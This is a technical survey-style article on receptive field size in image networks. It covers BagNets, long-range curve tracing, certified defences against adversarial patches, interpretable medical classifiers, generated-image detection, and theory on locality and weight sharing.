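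An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends with an average and a linear layer, so the same algebra splits its logit into 49 terms, one for each position in the last feature map. But each term can depend on pixels as far as 213 pixels away in every direction, so a high value at one position is not enough to identify which pixels caused it. In BagNet-33, those pixels must lie within that position's 33 × 33 patch.

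The breakdown is exact only down to individual patches, because the network combines the pixels inside a patch in as complicated a way as any other network. Neighbouring patches lie only 8 pixels apart, so a typical pixel belongs to about 17 of them. This close spacing makes the heat maps detailed but slows the network down. BagNets processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

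### How accurate BagNets are

Brendel and Bethge reported top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five classes with the highest logits. It is higher than the ordinary top-1 accuracy. The original ResNet-50, for example, has 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5 accuracy. The table's figures for ordinary networks come from *Models and pre-trained weights* in the PyTorch documentation.

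| Network | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-features systems before deep learning | up to 75% |
| AlexNet, the 2012 network that popularized deep learning for images | 79.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, a plain 16-layer network without skip connections | 90.4% |
| ResNet-50, original training | 92.9% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 95.4% |
| ViT-H/14, a large transformer pretrained on many more images | 98.7% |

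Patches of 17 × 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the image, were enough to match AlexNet. BagNet-33 made about 1.7 times as many top-5 errors as the original ResNet-50. This is the fairest comparison because Brendel and Bethge used PyTorch's default training script of the time. Newer training methods alone removed about a third of ResNet-50's errors, so the much larger gap between BagNet-33 and the best current networks is not due to small patches alone.

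An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on larger patches also classifies most images correctly. In *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022), a ResNet-50 that received one random patch per image in each pass through the training set reached a top-1 accuracy of 66.5% with 64-pixel patches, 72.4% with 96-pixel patches and 74.7% with 128-pixel patches. A network trained on full images reached 78.4%. A 64-pixel patch covers 8% of the image. The missing context also made training slower. With 96-pixel patches, accuracy was 70.8% after 100 passes and took 1,280 passes to reach 72.4%, whereas training on full images took 88 passes.

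Brendel and Bethge used the exact heat maps to find which patches gave the most evidence for each class. The strongest patches for the tench, a large fish, often showed human fingers in front of a greenish background. Fingers are a good clue to this class in ImageNet because anglers tend to hold a tench up to the camera like a trophy. Text was evidence for book jackets, which led the network to confuse them with T-shirts and websites. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer, and the flamingo's beak made it easy to confuse with a stork. Grooms were recognizable by the place where the suit meets the neck.

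Some errors make sense only at the scale of small patches. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both misclassified a picture of a cleaver, and BagNet-33 labelled it a Granny Smith apple. The patches responsible showed the edges of green cucumber slices, which look like the edge of an apple when nothing else is visible.

For BagNet-33, whether a patch contained evidence for a class mattered more than how strong that evidence was. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every value in its heat maps with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points at the best thresholds. The network can therefore classify most images by little more than counting the patches that look like each class.

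### Do ordinary networks decide in the same way?

BagNets' high accuracy shows that local evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet images, but ordinary networks may still rely on other evidence. Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that ordinary networks use local evidence too. The simplest was the correlation between a BagNet's logits and those of VGG-16, which was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. BagNet-33 and the ordinary networks also did worst on broadly the same classes. Brendel and Bethge treated the correlation as only a first hint, since it does not test how the networks reach their logits. Two accurate classifiers will agree on many images simply because both are right.

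A bag-of-features model gives the same output if the parts of an image change places. To test VGG-16 for this property, Brendel and Bethge used an algorithm that generates a new image with the original's feature statistics but not its arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these scrambled images, although people find many of them very hard to recognize. However, the test favours VGG-16 because the algorithm matches statistics of a network's own hidden layers, and so tends to preserve whatever that network responds to. The algorithm also works poorly for ResNets, so the finding does not extend to them.

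Masking tests how a network combines evidence from different parts of an image. In a BagNet, covering several well-separated patches together lowers the logit by exactly the sum of the drops from covering each patch alone. If covering a wheel lowers the bicycle logit by 2 and covering the saddle lowers it by 3, covering both lowers it by 5. An image of five loose wheels would also get a higher bicycle logit than a photograph of a real bicycle. In a network whose output depends on how the parts fit together, covering both could lower the logit by much more or much less than 5.

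Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid of squares and covered every second square in every second row with its average colour, which hid about a quarter of the image. They correlated the drop in class score from covering all these squares together with the sum of the drops from covering each one separately. For VGG-16, the two were highly correlated once the squares were wider than about 30 pixels, so distant parts of the image contributed almost independently. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. However, a correlation is unaffected by a constant factor between the two quantities, so it can be high even if the joint drop is always twice the sum of the separate drops.

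Finally, Brendel and Bethge tested whether BagNets and ordinary networks depend on the same places in an image. They covered the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that a heat map ranked highest, about 13% of the image, and recorded the probability that the tested network still gave to its leading class. A lower probability means the map found places that mattered more to that network. They compared BagNet maps with four standard attribution methods. The table shows two of these, the input gradient and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT, the best of the four, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input.

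| Network tested | Squares chosen by its input gradient | Squares chosen by DeepLIFT | Squares chosen by BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.369 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.528 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.602 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.589 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

The BagNet's maps did better than the attribution methods in every row, even though those methods had access to the network under test and the BagNet was a different network. The patches that carry evidence for a BagNet evidently matter to the other networks too. This does not show that the other networks just add the patches up, because a network that relies on a wheel being in the right place relative to a frame will also lose confidence if the wheel disappears. With the same squares removed, ResNet-152 kept more than twice as much confidence as VGG-16, which fits the earlier result on interactions.

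Brendel and Bethge concluded that many networks trained on ImageNet follow, at least in part, a bag-of-features strategy, and that deep learning's gains over older classifiers came mostly from finer tuning of local features. Their evidence is good for VGG-16 but weaker for the deeper networks, because those show more interaction between parts of the image and the scrambling test cannot be applied to them.

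### Solving a shape task with a local cue

A task designed to require global shape gives a sharper test. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), including Brendel and Bethge, trained networks to tell whether an image contains a closed outline. Each 256-pixel-wide image contained one main figure of three to nine straight lines, either closed or with a gap, surrounded by 10 to 25 distracting pieces of one or two lines each. Every closed image had an almost identical open partner to keep other differences small. People are thought to solve such tasks by following the line and joining its pieces into a whole.

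A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 14,000 of these images reached 99.95% accuracy. Nineteen people reached 88.4% when they saw two images for a tenth of a second each and had to choose the one with the closed figure. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the network had no time limit and saw one image at a time.

BagNet-33 reached almost 90% on a task that its designers expected to need global integration, even though no unit's receptive field covered a whole figure. Its heat maps showed that it used a local clue. Open figures had some short lines, so a loose end could lie close to a corner. The lines in the distractors were at least 32 pixels long, so a short line with a loose end could only belong to an open figure.

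Funke and colleagues then checked whether ResNet-50 used the same clue. They made new images in which the two-line distractors had one long line and one short one, so that loose ends on short lines appeared in both classes. BagNet-33 failed on these images, while ResNet-50 still did well without further training. ResNet-50 therefore did not depend heavily on the clue that BagNet-33 needed, although the two networks have similar architectures and both solved the original task. A BagNet's success shows that a local solution exists, but an ordinary network trained on the same images may have found a different one.

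ResNet-50 had not learned the general idea of a closed figure either. It also worked on images without distractors, figures with more than nine lines and curved outlines up to 100 pixels across. But its accuracy fell to about chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, even after Funke and colleagues adjusted its decision threshold for each new set of images. How it classified the figures is still unknown.

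The group also used BagNet-33 to revisit a claim about human vision. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs until people could barely recognize them. When the crops were made slightly smaller or blurrier, recognition dropped by an average of 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer models, which suggested that people use features the models lack. Funke and colleagues instead searched for the smallest crops that BagNet-33 itself could recognize, and its confidence then dropped by 0.99. The search succeeded for only three of the nine photographs from the original study and about 60% of the ImageNet images. In those cases, the network depended on precise small details as much as people do, but the details were different.

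### Tracing a long curve

Some tasks can't be solved from any collection of small patches. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such task, Pathfinder. Each image is 150 pixels wide and contains two long, curving, dashed paths, several shorter distractor paths and two white circles. The network must decide whether the circles lie at the two ends of the same path or on different paths. The paths are 6, 9 or 14 dashes long, and longer paths make the task harder.

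Counting local features cannot solve this task. Every image has two long paths, and circles mark two of their four ends whichever answer is correct. A patch around a circle therefore looks the same in both cases, as does a patch from the middle of a path. A BagNet with patches much shorter than the paths would have no features to count that distinguish the two cases.

Networks that could see the whole image also struggled. Linsley and colleagues trained each network on 900,000 images for each path length. Networks with one feature-extraction layer learned 6-dash paths but performed at chance on longer ones, even with 20 × 20 kernels. Most networks with three layers learned the 9-dash paths. Of the five-layer networks, only the one with 20 × 20 kernels came close to solving the 14-dash version. Adding dilation, or an operation that links distant positions directly, made no clear difference.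 Of the ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, only the deepest solved the task.

Their own network solved it with one recurrent layer, which applies the same weights repeatedly. Each unit exchanges signals with its neighbours, and every repetition carries information further across the image. The network needed four repetitions for 6-dash paths, six for 9-dash paths and eight for 14-dash paths, which suggests it follows the path piece by piece. ResNet-152 needed nearly 1,000 times as many weights for similar accuracy, and three networks designed to label every pixel solved the task with 200 to 400 times as many.

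Later work showed that some of these failures came from training. Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, used only 60,000 images per path length, but trained every network 20 times with different learning rates and starting weights and kept the best result. This time ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 solved the task at every length. ResNet-18 still fell behind on the longer paths, and so did a U-Net, the kind of network that had done well in the earlier study. Widening ResNet-18 to about as many weights as ResNet-50 helped, but it remained far behind.

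Receptive field size cannot explain the difference between the two ResNets. Their theoretical receptive fields are almost equally wide and far larger than the images, and in the versions trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 even has the wider effective field. Kim, Linsley and colleagues argue that a feedforward network, which passes information through its layers only once, must learn a separate template for each of the many shapes a path can take. Depth helps it learn these templates. A recurrent network can instead reuse one local rule.

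They also tested people, who had between 0.8 and 1.3 seconds per image and did equally well on short and long paths. On the hardest images, the recurrent network explained 72% of the consistent variation in people's answers, compared with 43% for ResNet-152 and 23% for ResNet-50. The ResNets could solve the task, but the images that were hard for them differed from those that were hard for people. This does not prove that recurrence is necessary because, as Funke and colleagues point out, any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a deeper feedforward one.

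Results from other architectures support the same conclusion about reach. *Cyclic orthogonal convolutions for long-range integration of features* (2020) describes CycleNet, in which a unit can draw on every pixel after one short cycle of layers. CycleNet reached nearly 100% accuracy on some versions of Pathfinder, but longer paths also required a more expressive network, so a large receptive field alone may not be enough.

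The benchmark *Long Range Arena* (2020) made the task harder in another way. It shrinks each image to 32 × 32 pixels and presents it as a single row of 1,024 pixels, so a network has to learn which pixels were neighbours. Path-X is a larger version with 16,384 pixels. A transformer can link any two pixels in its first layer, so its receptive field does not limit it on the shorter version. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) compared transformers with S4, a network whose layers are equivalent to convolutions with kernels as long as the input. They also pretrained both kinds of network to fill in hidden pixels, using only the task's own training images. Chance accuracy is 50%.

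| Network | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained only on the task | 71.4% | chance |
| Transformer of similar size, pretrained | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Larger transformer, trained only on the task | 76.6% | 84.7% |
| Larger transformer, pretrained | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| S4, trained only on the task | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| S4, pretrained | 94.9% | 96.9% |

S4 started with a structure suited to long distances and learned the task without pretraining. The transformers came close only after pretraining to predict missing pixels from the remaining ones. Pretraining also helped S4 on the longer version of the task, with 65,536 pixels, raising its accuracy from 67.8% to 87.1%. All these networks were capable of solving the task, but their architecture and training determined whether they learned to do so.

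Curve tracing remained difficult for much larger systems in spring 2026. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models had to follow a spiral and list the eight coloured dots along it in order. As the turns of the spiral moved closer together, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3% and Gemini3-Flash's from 96.0% to 48.3%, while human accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6%. Most models increasingly jumped to the neighbouring turn. Stronger models have come out since.

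Hong and colleagues also studied a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by applying a simple classifier to its internal representation of the patch around each dot. The classifier could always recover the colour of the dot in that patch. It recovered the colour of the next dot along the path 57.0% of the time when the path was alone, 48.4% with one other path nearby and 36.6% with two. Across the same three conditions, the model's tracing accuracy fell from 100% to 98% and then to 28%.

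## When is a small receptive field worth choosing?

A BagNet cannot trace a long curve, and even on ordinary photographs BagNet-33 makes more mistakes than the ResNet-50 it derives from. But a small receptive field guarantees, before training starts, that any one region of the image can affect only a few positions in the last feature map. Designers have used this to defend classifiers against tampering. A small receptive field also guarantees that each position depends only on a small, known patch, which designers have used to produce heat maps that doctors can check. Small receptive fields suit tasks that depend on tiny clues too, such as detecting the traces that image generators leave.

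### Limiting what an adversarial patch can reach

An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a printed sticker on a road sign, whose pixels an attacker chooses to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of ImageNet photographs after the attacker changed 3% of the pixels.

A small receptive field limits how many positions in the last feature map such a patch can touch. Take a single row of pixels, with a patch $p$ pixels wide and receptive fields $r$ pixels wide. A field overlaps the patch only if its left edge falls within a stretch of $p + r - 1$ pixels, which begins $r - 1$ pixels to the left of the patch and ends at the patch's last pixel. Neighbouring fields start $s$ pixels apart, so the number that can start inside this stretch is at most

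$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

A 32 × 32 patch covers 2% of a standard 224-pixel image. In BagNet-17, with $r = 17$ and $s = 8$, the patch can touch at most 48/8 = 6 positions per side, or 36 of the 676 positions in the 26 × 26 map (5%). In BagNet-33, it can touch at most 8 positions per side, or 11% of the map.

For ResNet-50, with $r = 427$ and $s = 32$, the formula gives 15 positions per side, but the map is only 7 positions wide, so the bound excludes no positions. The patch does overlap the receptive fields of all 49 positions, because it is too wide to fit inside the ten-pixel margin outside the top-left unit's receptive field.

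A patch can fall within a unit's receptive field without controlling its output, because the unit depends mostly on the middle of its field. In the ResNet-50 test, 59.9% of the map's positions already favoured a wrong class without the patch, and the patch raised this to 84.4%. The attack succeeded so often because the patch also produced extremely large evidence values, and a few of these can outweigh all the other values in a plain average. BagNets average too, so a small receptive field alone doesn't guarantee robustness to patches.

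### From a bound to a certificate

PatchGuard replaces the average with robust masking. For each class, it sets negative evidence to zero, then deletes the 6 × 6 window of the map that has the most evidence for that class. It predicts the class with the most remaining evidence.

This limits what an attacker can gain. Let $t$ be a wrong class's evidence outside the patch's window, and $e$ the evidence the attacker plants inside it. The defence deletes the strongest window, which holds at least $e$, so the class keeps at most $t$ however large $e$ is. For the true class, an attacker can at worst remove all the evidence inside the window, after which the defence deletes the strongest remaining window. If the true class's remaining evidence still exceeds every wrong class's $t$ at each of the 441 possible window positions, no patch of that size can change the answer, and the image is certified.

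An image can pass the certificate only if its evidence is spread out. Suppose there are eight positions in a row and a patch can touch two neighbouring ones. If the true class has evidence of 3 at every position and a wrong class has 1, the attacker removes 6 of the true class's 24 and the defence removes another 6, leaving 12. The wrong class keeps at most 6, so the image passes. If the same 24 instead sits in four neighbouring positions with 6 each, the attacker removes two of them and the defence removes the other two. The true class then has no evidence left, and the image fails.

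Training can encourage this spread. When Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet-17 further with its strongest region of evidence masked, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 13.3% to 26.0%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the procedure certifies, so no attack with a single square patch of the assumed size can reduce accuracy below that share.

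The defence classified 54.6% of unmodified photographs correctly, compared with 56.5% for an undefended BagNet-17 and 76.1% for ResNet-50. Nearly all of the loss relative to ResNet-50 therefore came from the small receptive field rather than from masking. On ImageNette, a subset of ten easily distinguished classes, the defence reached 95.0% ordinary and 86.7% certified accuracy.

The best field size depends on the size of the patch. On CIFAR-10's small images, Xiang and colleagues tested a patch covering 6.2% of the pixels. Shrinking the field from 33 to 9 pixels raised certified accuracy from 20.6% to 37.5%, but cut ordinary accuracy from 87.9% to 75.0%.

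### Defences that do not need a small field

*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a defence that masks the image instead of the feature map, so it works with any classifier. It places a set of square masks so that any patch of the assumed size fits entirely inside at least one of them, then classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and classifies the image again with every possible second mask added in turn. If a minority answer stays the same under all the second masks, the defence returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

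The guarantee holds whenever the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. One mask hides the patch completely, which makes the attacked image identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier gives the correct label whichever second mask is added. If another first mask leads to a wrong label, that label can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of them hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label.

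Double masking is slow because the whole network has to run many times per image. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas. Its first layers have small receptive fields and run once. It then applies double masking to their feature map, so only the remaining layers run repeatedly. In the fastest versions, those layers are the final average and a linear classifier. The table gives ImageNet results for one 32-pixel patch.

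| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 80.1% | 0% | 296 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| PatchCURE with BagNet-17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115 |
| PatchCURE with BagNet-33 | 70.8% | 42.2% | 137 |
| PatchCURE with a transformer, fields of 224 × 32 pixels | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

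Part of the improvement over PatchGuard came from newer training, which raised the accuracy of an undefended BagNet-17 from 56.5% to 67.3%. The transformer in the fifth row restricts attention to separate strips of the image, so a 32-pixel patch can touch at most two of the seven strips. It ran almost as fast as an undefended transformer and ninety times as fast as PatchCleanser, but its ordinary accuracy was 4 points lower than PatchCleanser's and its certified accuracy was 17 points lower. Speed is now the main reason to choose a small receptive field for defending against patches.

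*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy with a single round of masking, but its voting rule does not seem to support such a strong guarantee. Every patch lies inside $k$ masks. When the masked copies of an image disagree, the rule returns a class with exactly $k$ votes if there is one, and the majority class otherwise. If a patch fooled all but one of the copies in which it is not fully covered, the true class would have $k + 1$ votes and the rule would return the wrong class by majority.

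Masking the image also fails when the evidence sits in one place, as in the row of eight positions. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs. A single mask can hide the digits of a speed limit, which makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With normally trained classifiers, the defence certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs. Training a ResNet-50 on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks raised this to 60.0% but lowered the defended network's accuracy on clean signs by 2.4 points. A BagNet with robust masking would probably have the same difficulty, since its evidence would also come from the digits.

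All these certificates start from a clean test image, but a deployed system may receive images that already carry a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that the earlier masking defences can never certify an image whose patch has already fooled the undefended classifier, even if they recover the right label. One of the masks hides the patch, so the masked copies cannot all agree with the classifier's answer on the unmasked image.

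MRCert uses up to four masks at once to get around this. It certified 24.8% of the ImageNet images that were successfully attacked with 32-pixel patches, while PatchCURE certified none. The extra masks hide more of the image, so MRCert's certified accuracy on clean images was lower, 39.5% compared with 53.4% for a slower and more accurate version of PatchCURE.

### Medical images

A small receptive field suits medical imaging because many diseases show up as small lesions, and a doctor who uses a classifier needs to know which spot caused its answer. Djoumessi and colleagues have built several classifiers for eye disease on BagNets.

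*This actually looks like that* (2024) describes Proto-BagNet, a network that detects drusen in cross-sectional scans of the retina. Drusen are fatty deposits under the retina and a typical sign of age-related macular degeneration. The network learns ten prototypes, five for scans with drusen and five for scans without, and classifies a new scan by how closely its patches resemble them.

When ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype network, uses ResNet-50 to extract features, it shows a match as a highlighted region of the scan, but the matched feature can depend on pixels far outside that region. In Proto-BagNet, a match comes from a single 33 × 33 patch, which the doctor can inspect. For drusen, Proto-BagNet's accuracy was comparable to that of ProtoPNet, an ordinary BagNet and ResNet-50.

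Other diagnoses depend on how lesions are distributed. One standard criterion for severe diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is extensive bleeding in all four quadrants of the retina. A network that averages evidence from patches can respond to the amount of bleeding, but it gives the same answer whether the bleeding is spread across all four quadrants or confined to one.

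Adding transformer layers on top of a BagNet lets the network combine information from distant parts of a retinal image. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) does this and produces a heat map for each class in a single pass. In an example of severe diabetic retinopathy, a sparse version of the network, whose heat maps have fewer active positions, showed focused evidence for the correct class and almost no positive evidence for the others. Without sparsity, the heat maps for the wrong classes mixed positive and negative evidence.

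The heat maps also correlated strongly with the transformer's attention maps, which the paper takes as a sign that the network captures long-range relations in an interpretable way. However, attention mixes information between positions, so the heat maps lose the guarantee that a plain BagNet gives. Two maps from the same network can agree and still miss the lesions an eye specialist would mark.

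### Detecting generated images

Image generators usually build a picture by enlarging smaller feature maps, which leaves faint irregularities in fine texture. A detector may need only a few neighbouring pixels to find them. In *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*, Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) tested this with LaDeDa, a relative of BagNet that scores every 9 × 9 patch and averages the scores.

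LaDeDa was trained on real photographs and on fakes from one generator, ProGAN, then tested on 16 generators. Its average precision, which measures how reliably a detector ranks fakes above real images, was 98.9%, compared with 96.7% for the best competing detector. A network with only four convolutional layers and about 1,300 parameters, trained to imitate LaDeDa's patch scores, reached 97.5% on the first of the two benchmarks.

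Part of this success came from the file format. The benchmarks stored real photographs as JPEG files, which lose some detail through compression, and fakes as PNG files, which lose none. Cavia and colleagues applied fairly mild JPEG compression to only the fakes in a set of 3,000 images. LaDeDa's accuracy fell from 100% to 52.9%, where guessing would give 50%. A detector using whole-image features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, fell less, from 88.0% to 66.5%.

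Images from Reddit, X and Facebook were also much harder for the detectors. The best of six detectors trained on the ProGAN data reached 68.3% accuracy. After training on 2,400 Reddit images instead, LaDeDa averaged 85.7% across the three platforms, more than any other detector in the test. JPEG compression also no longer affected it much. Adding the CLIP detector's score to LaDeDa's raised average precision by at least 3 points, so features of the whole image contain clues that 9 × 9 patches lack.

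*Nearly Solved?* (2024) suggests that LaDeDa's reliance on tiny patches also makes it sensitive to pixel changes too small for people to notice. The counting bound would not protect against such changes, because an attacker who can slightly alter the whole image can affect every position in the map.

Cavia and colleagues tested LaDeDa on images from generators available by mid-2024, so their results do not show how well it detects images from 2025 and 2026 generators. In their experiments, detectors trained on ProGAN images did poorly on social media images, and vice versa. Training LaDeDa on both kinds together restored its performance on each, so a detector of this type probably needs new training images whenever generators or social media platforms' image processing change.

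## What does weight sharing add to locality, and must either be built in?

BagNets have both small receptive fields and shared weights, so their results cannot show what each constraint contributes. Locally connected networks have locality without weight sharing, so comparing them with fully connected and convolutional networks can separate the two. These comparisons suggest that weight sharing helps most when training images are scarce and the decisive pattern can appear anywhere in the image. With many images, locality accounts for most of the advantage of convolutional networks over fully connected ones. Neither constraint has to be built in, but a network that learns them from data needs far more weights, computation or examples.

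### LeCun's digit experiment

In a 1989 report, Yann LeCun added the two constraints step by step to small networks that classified handwritten digits. He started with 120 digits drawn with a mouse, 12 for each numeral. He placed each drawing at four neighbouring horizontal positions to make 480 images of 16 × 16 pixels, then used 320 for training and 160 for testing.

| Network | Hidden layers | Connections | Separate weights | Test accuracy |
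|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | none | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | one, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | two, locally connected | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | two local layers, with shared weights in the lower one | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | two local layers, both with shared weights | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

All five networks classified every training image correctly, so the differences come from generalization. Test accuracy was 1.5 points higher for the locally connected Net-3 than for the fully connected Net-2, a difference of about two test images that could easily be chance. Sharing weights in one layer added 5.5 points, and sharing them in both added another 4.4.

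The networks differed in more than their constraints. Net-3 has one more hidden layer than Net-2, and Net-4 and Net-5 have more feature maps than Net-3. The test also favoured weight sharing. If the split into training and test images was random, about 97% of the test images had a shifted copy of the same drawing in the training set. A network could therefore do well by recognizing a familiar drawing shifted a few pixels left or right, which shared weights make easy.

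Locality can help even without weight sharing. In simulations from *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988), restricting the receptive fields of the hidden units lowered the network's intrinsic entropy, a measure of how wide a range of functions an architecture can compute, and generalization on a simple artificial task improved steadily.

### How many examples each network needs

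Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, proved how much each constraint can save on a task that imitates finding an object in a cluttered photograph. An input consists of $k$ patches with $d$ numbers each. One random patch contains a signal, a fixed vector $w^*$ of length 1, multiplied by a label $y$ that is either +1 or −1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ covers all the patches:

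$$x^{(i)} = y\,w^* + \text{noise} \quad \text{in the signal's patch}, \qquad x^{(j)} = \text{noise} \quad \text{in every other patch}$$

The network does not know $w^*$ in advance and must output $y$ wherever the signal appears.

All three networks have one hidden layer with $k$ units and sum the units' outputs. Each unit takes the dot product of its input and weights and returns zero if the result's absolute value is below a threshold, which filters out weak noise. Each unit has $kd$ weights in the fully connected network and $d$ in the locally connected one, where it covers a single patch. The units of the convolutional network share one set of $d$ weights.

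The bounds come from how averaging reduces noise. Averaging $m$ noisy copies of a vector with $D$ entries leaves a squared error of $\sigma^2/m$ in each entry, or $\sigma^2 D/m$ in total. To keep the total below a fixed level, $m$ must grow in proportion to $\sigma^2 D$.

A fully connected network has to learn a separate signal vector for each of the $k$ positions, and each vector could point in almost any direction in $kd$ dimensions. Each position therefore needs about $\sigma^2 kd$ examples with the signal there. Only one example in $k$ has the signal at a given position, so the network needs about $\sigma^2 k^2 d$ examples in total. Locality removes one factor of $k$, because each unit is already restricted to the right patch and only has to learn $d$ weights. The other factor remains, because examples with the signal in one patch don't help train the units for the other patches. Weight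 sharing removes that factor too, because every example trains the same $d$ weights.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its last column also leaves out $\sigma^2$.

| Network | Examples needed, at least | Examples that are enough | With $k = d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $\sigma^2 k^2 d$ | | at least 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | $\sigma^2 kd$ | $\sigma^2 k(k+d)$ | 10,000 to 20,000 |
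| Convolutional | | $\sigma^2(k+d)$ | 200 |

By the simple argument, the convolutional network should need $d$ examples, but the proven figure is $k + d$. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra $k$ to their analysis of gradient descent, and suggest that using a fast training method could also really require those extra examples.

That training method takes two steps. After the first, the weights point only slightly towards the signal, with a cosine similarity on the order of $\sqrt{(k+d)/kd}$, or about 0.14 for $k = d = 100$. This is enough for the threshold to suppress most patches that contain only noise, so the second step averages mainly over patches with the signal and recovers it well.

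These figures describe how the requirements grow and do not predict the size of a real training set. The theorems assume that $k$ and $d$ are large and that $\sigma$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 100 patches, that limits the noise to about 0.1 per entry, so the noise vector in a patch of 100 numbers is at most about as long as the signal vector. The locally connected bound also contains a separate term of $80k\ln(kd)$, which is about 74,000 for $k = d = 100$. The proof therefore separates the networks only for much larger inputs.

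The lower bounds also need an assumption about training. Since a fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one, some training algorithm could learn with no more examples. Lahoti and colleagues therefore consider only training that is equivariant to rotation, meaning that it produces an equally good network if every input vector is rotated in the same way. Ordinary gradient descent from random Gaussian weights has this property in a fully connected network. A rotation can mix all the pixels together, so such training cannot use the fact that certain pixels form a patch.

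Earlier proofs made the same kind of assumption but used less image-like data. In one by Li and colleagues, the label depended on whether the first or second half of the input had the larger sum of squares, so no pattern moved. The newer task adds movement, but each input has only one signal, which always fits exactly into one patch. In real photographs, several objects appear at once, and an object's parts have to be in the right arrangement. A single hidden layer with one kernel cannot check that arrangement.

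### A task where sharing gains nothing

Weight sharing reduces the number of training examples needed only if the same pattern appears in different places. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, studied a task in which the pattern never moves. Each input is a row of $n$ bits with values +1 or −1, and the label depends on $k$ neighbouring bits at one unknown but fixed position.

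Suppose there are 1,000 bits and the label depends on 10 consecutive ones. A network with kernels of width 10 has only 991 windows. A random kernel of positive and negative weights responds to exactly one of the 1,024 possible 10-bit patterns, so with about 95,000 random kernels, the network has a 99% chance of covering every pattern many times over. Training then only has to find the right window and learn which patterns there mean +1. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that gradient descent does this in a reasonable number of steps, as long as the number of relevant bits $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of bits $n$.

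A fully connected network starts with no preference for neighbouring bits, so it has to distinguish among about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of 10 bits. In the hardest version of the task, the label is the product of the 10 bits. Flipping any one of them flips the label, so nine of the ten are not enough to predict it better than chance. The expected squared length of the starting gradient for the output weights is at most proportional to the number of hidden units divided by the number of possible sets. With 100,000 hidden units, that ratio is about $4 \times 10^{-19}$, which is so small that training hardly gets started.

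The proof for the convolutional network also works without weight sharing, so a locally connected network solves the task too. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz take this as a hint that locality is the main reason convolutional networks do better. Their task can't establish that for photographs, because it fixes the pattern's position, and sharing helps when the position varies. The result also concerns computation, whereas Lahoti and colleagues count the training examples needed. A fully connected network fails on this task because gradient descent gets almost no signal, even with unlimited data.

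Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also tested whether convolutional networks do better simply because they have fewer weights. On CIFAR-10, they compared networks with two, four and six layers and many different widths. The convolutional networks were more accurate than the fully connected ones whatever the number of weights.

### Measuring both constraints on real images

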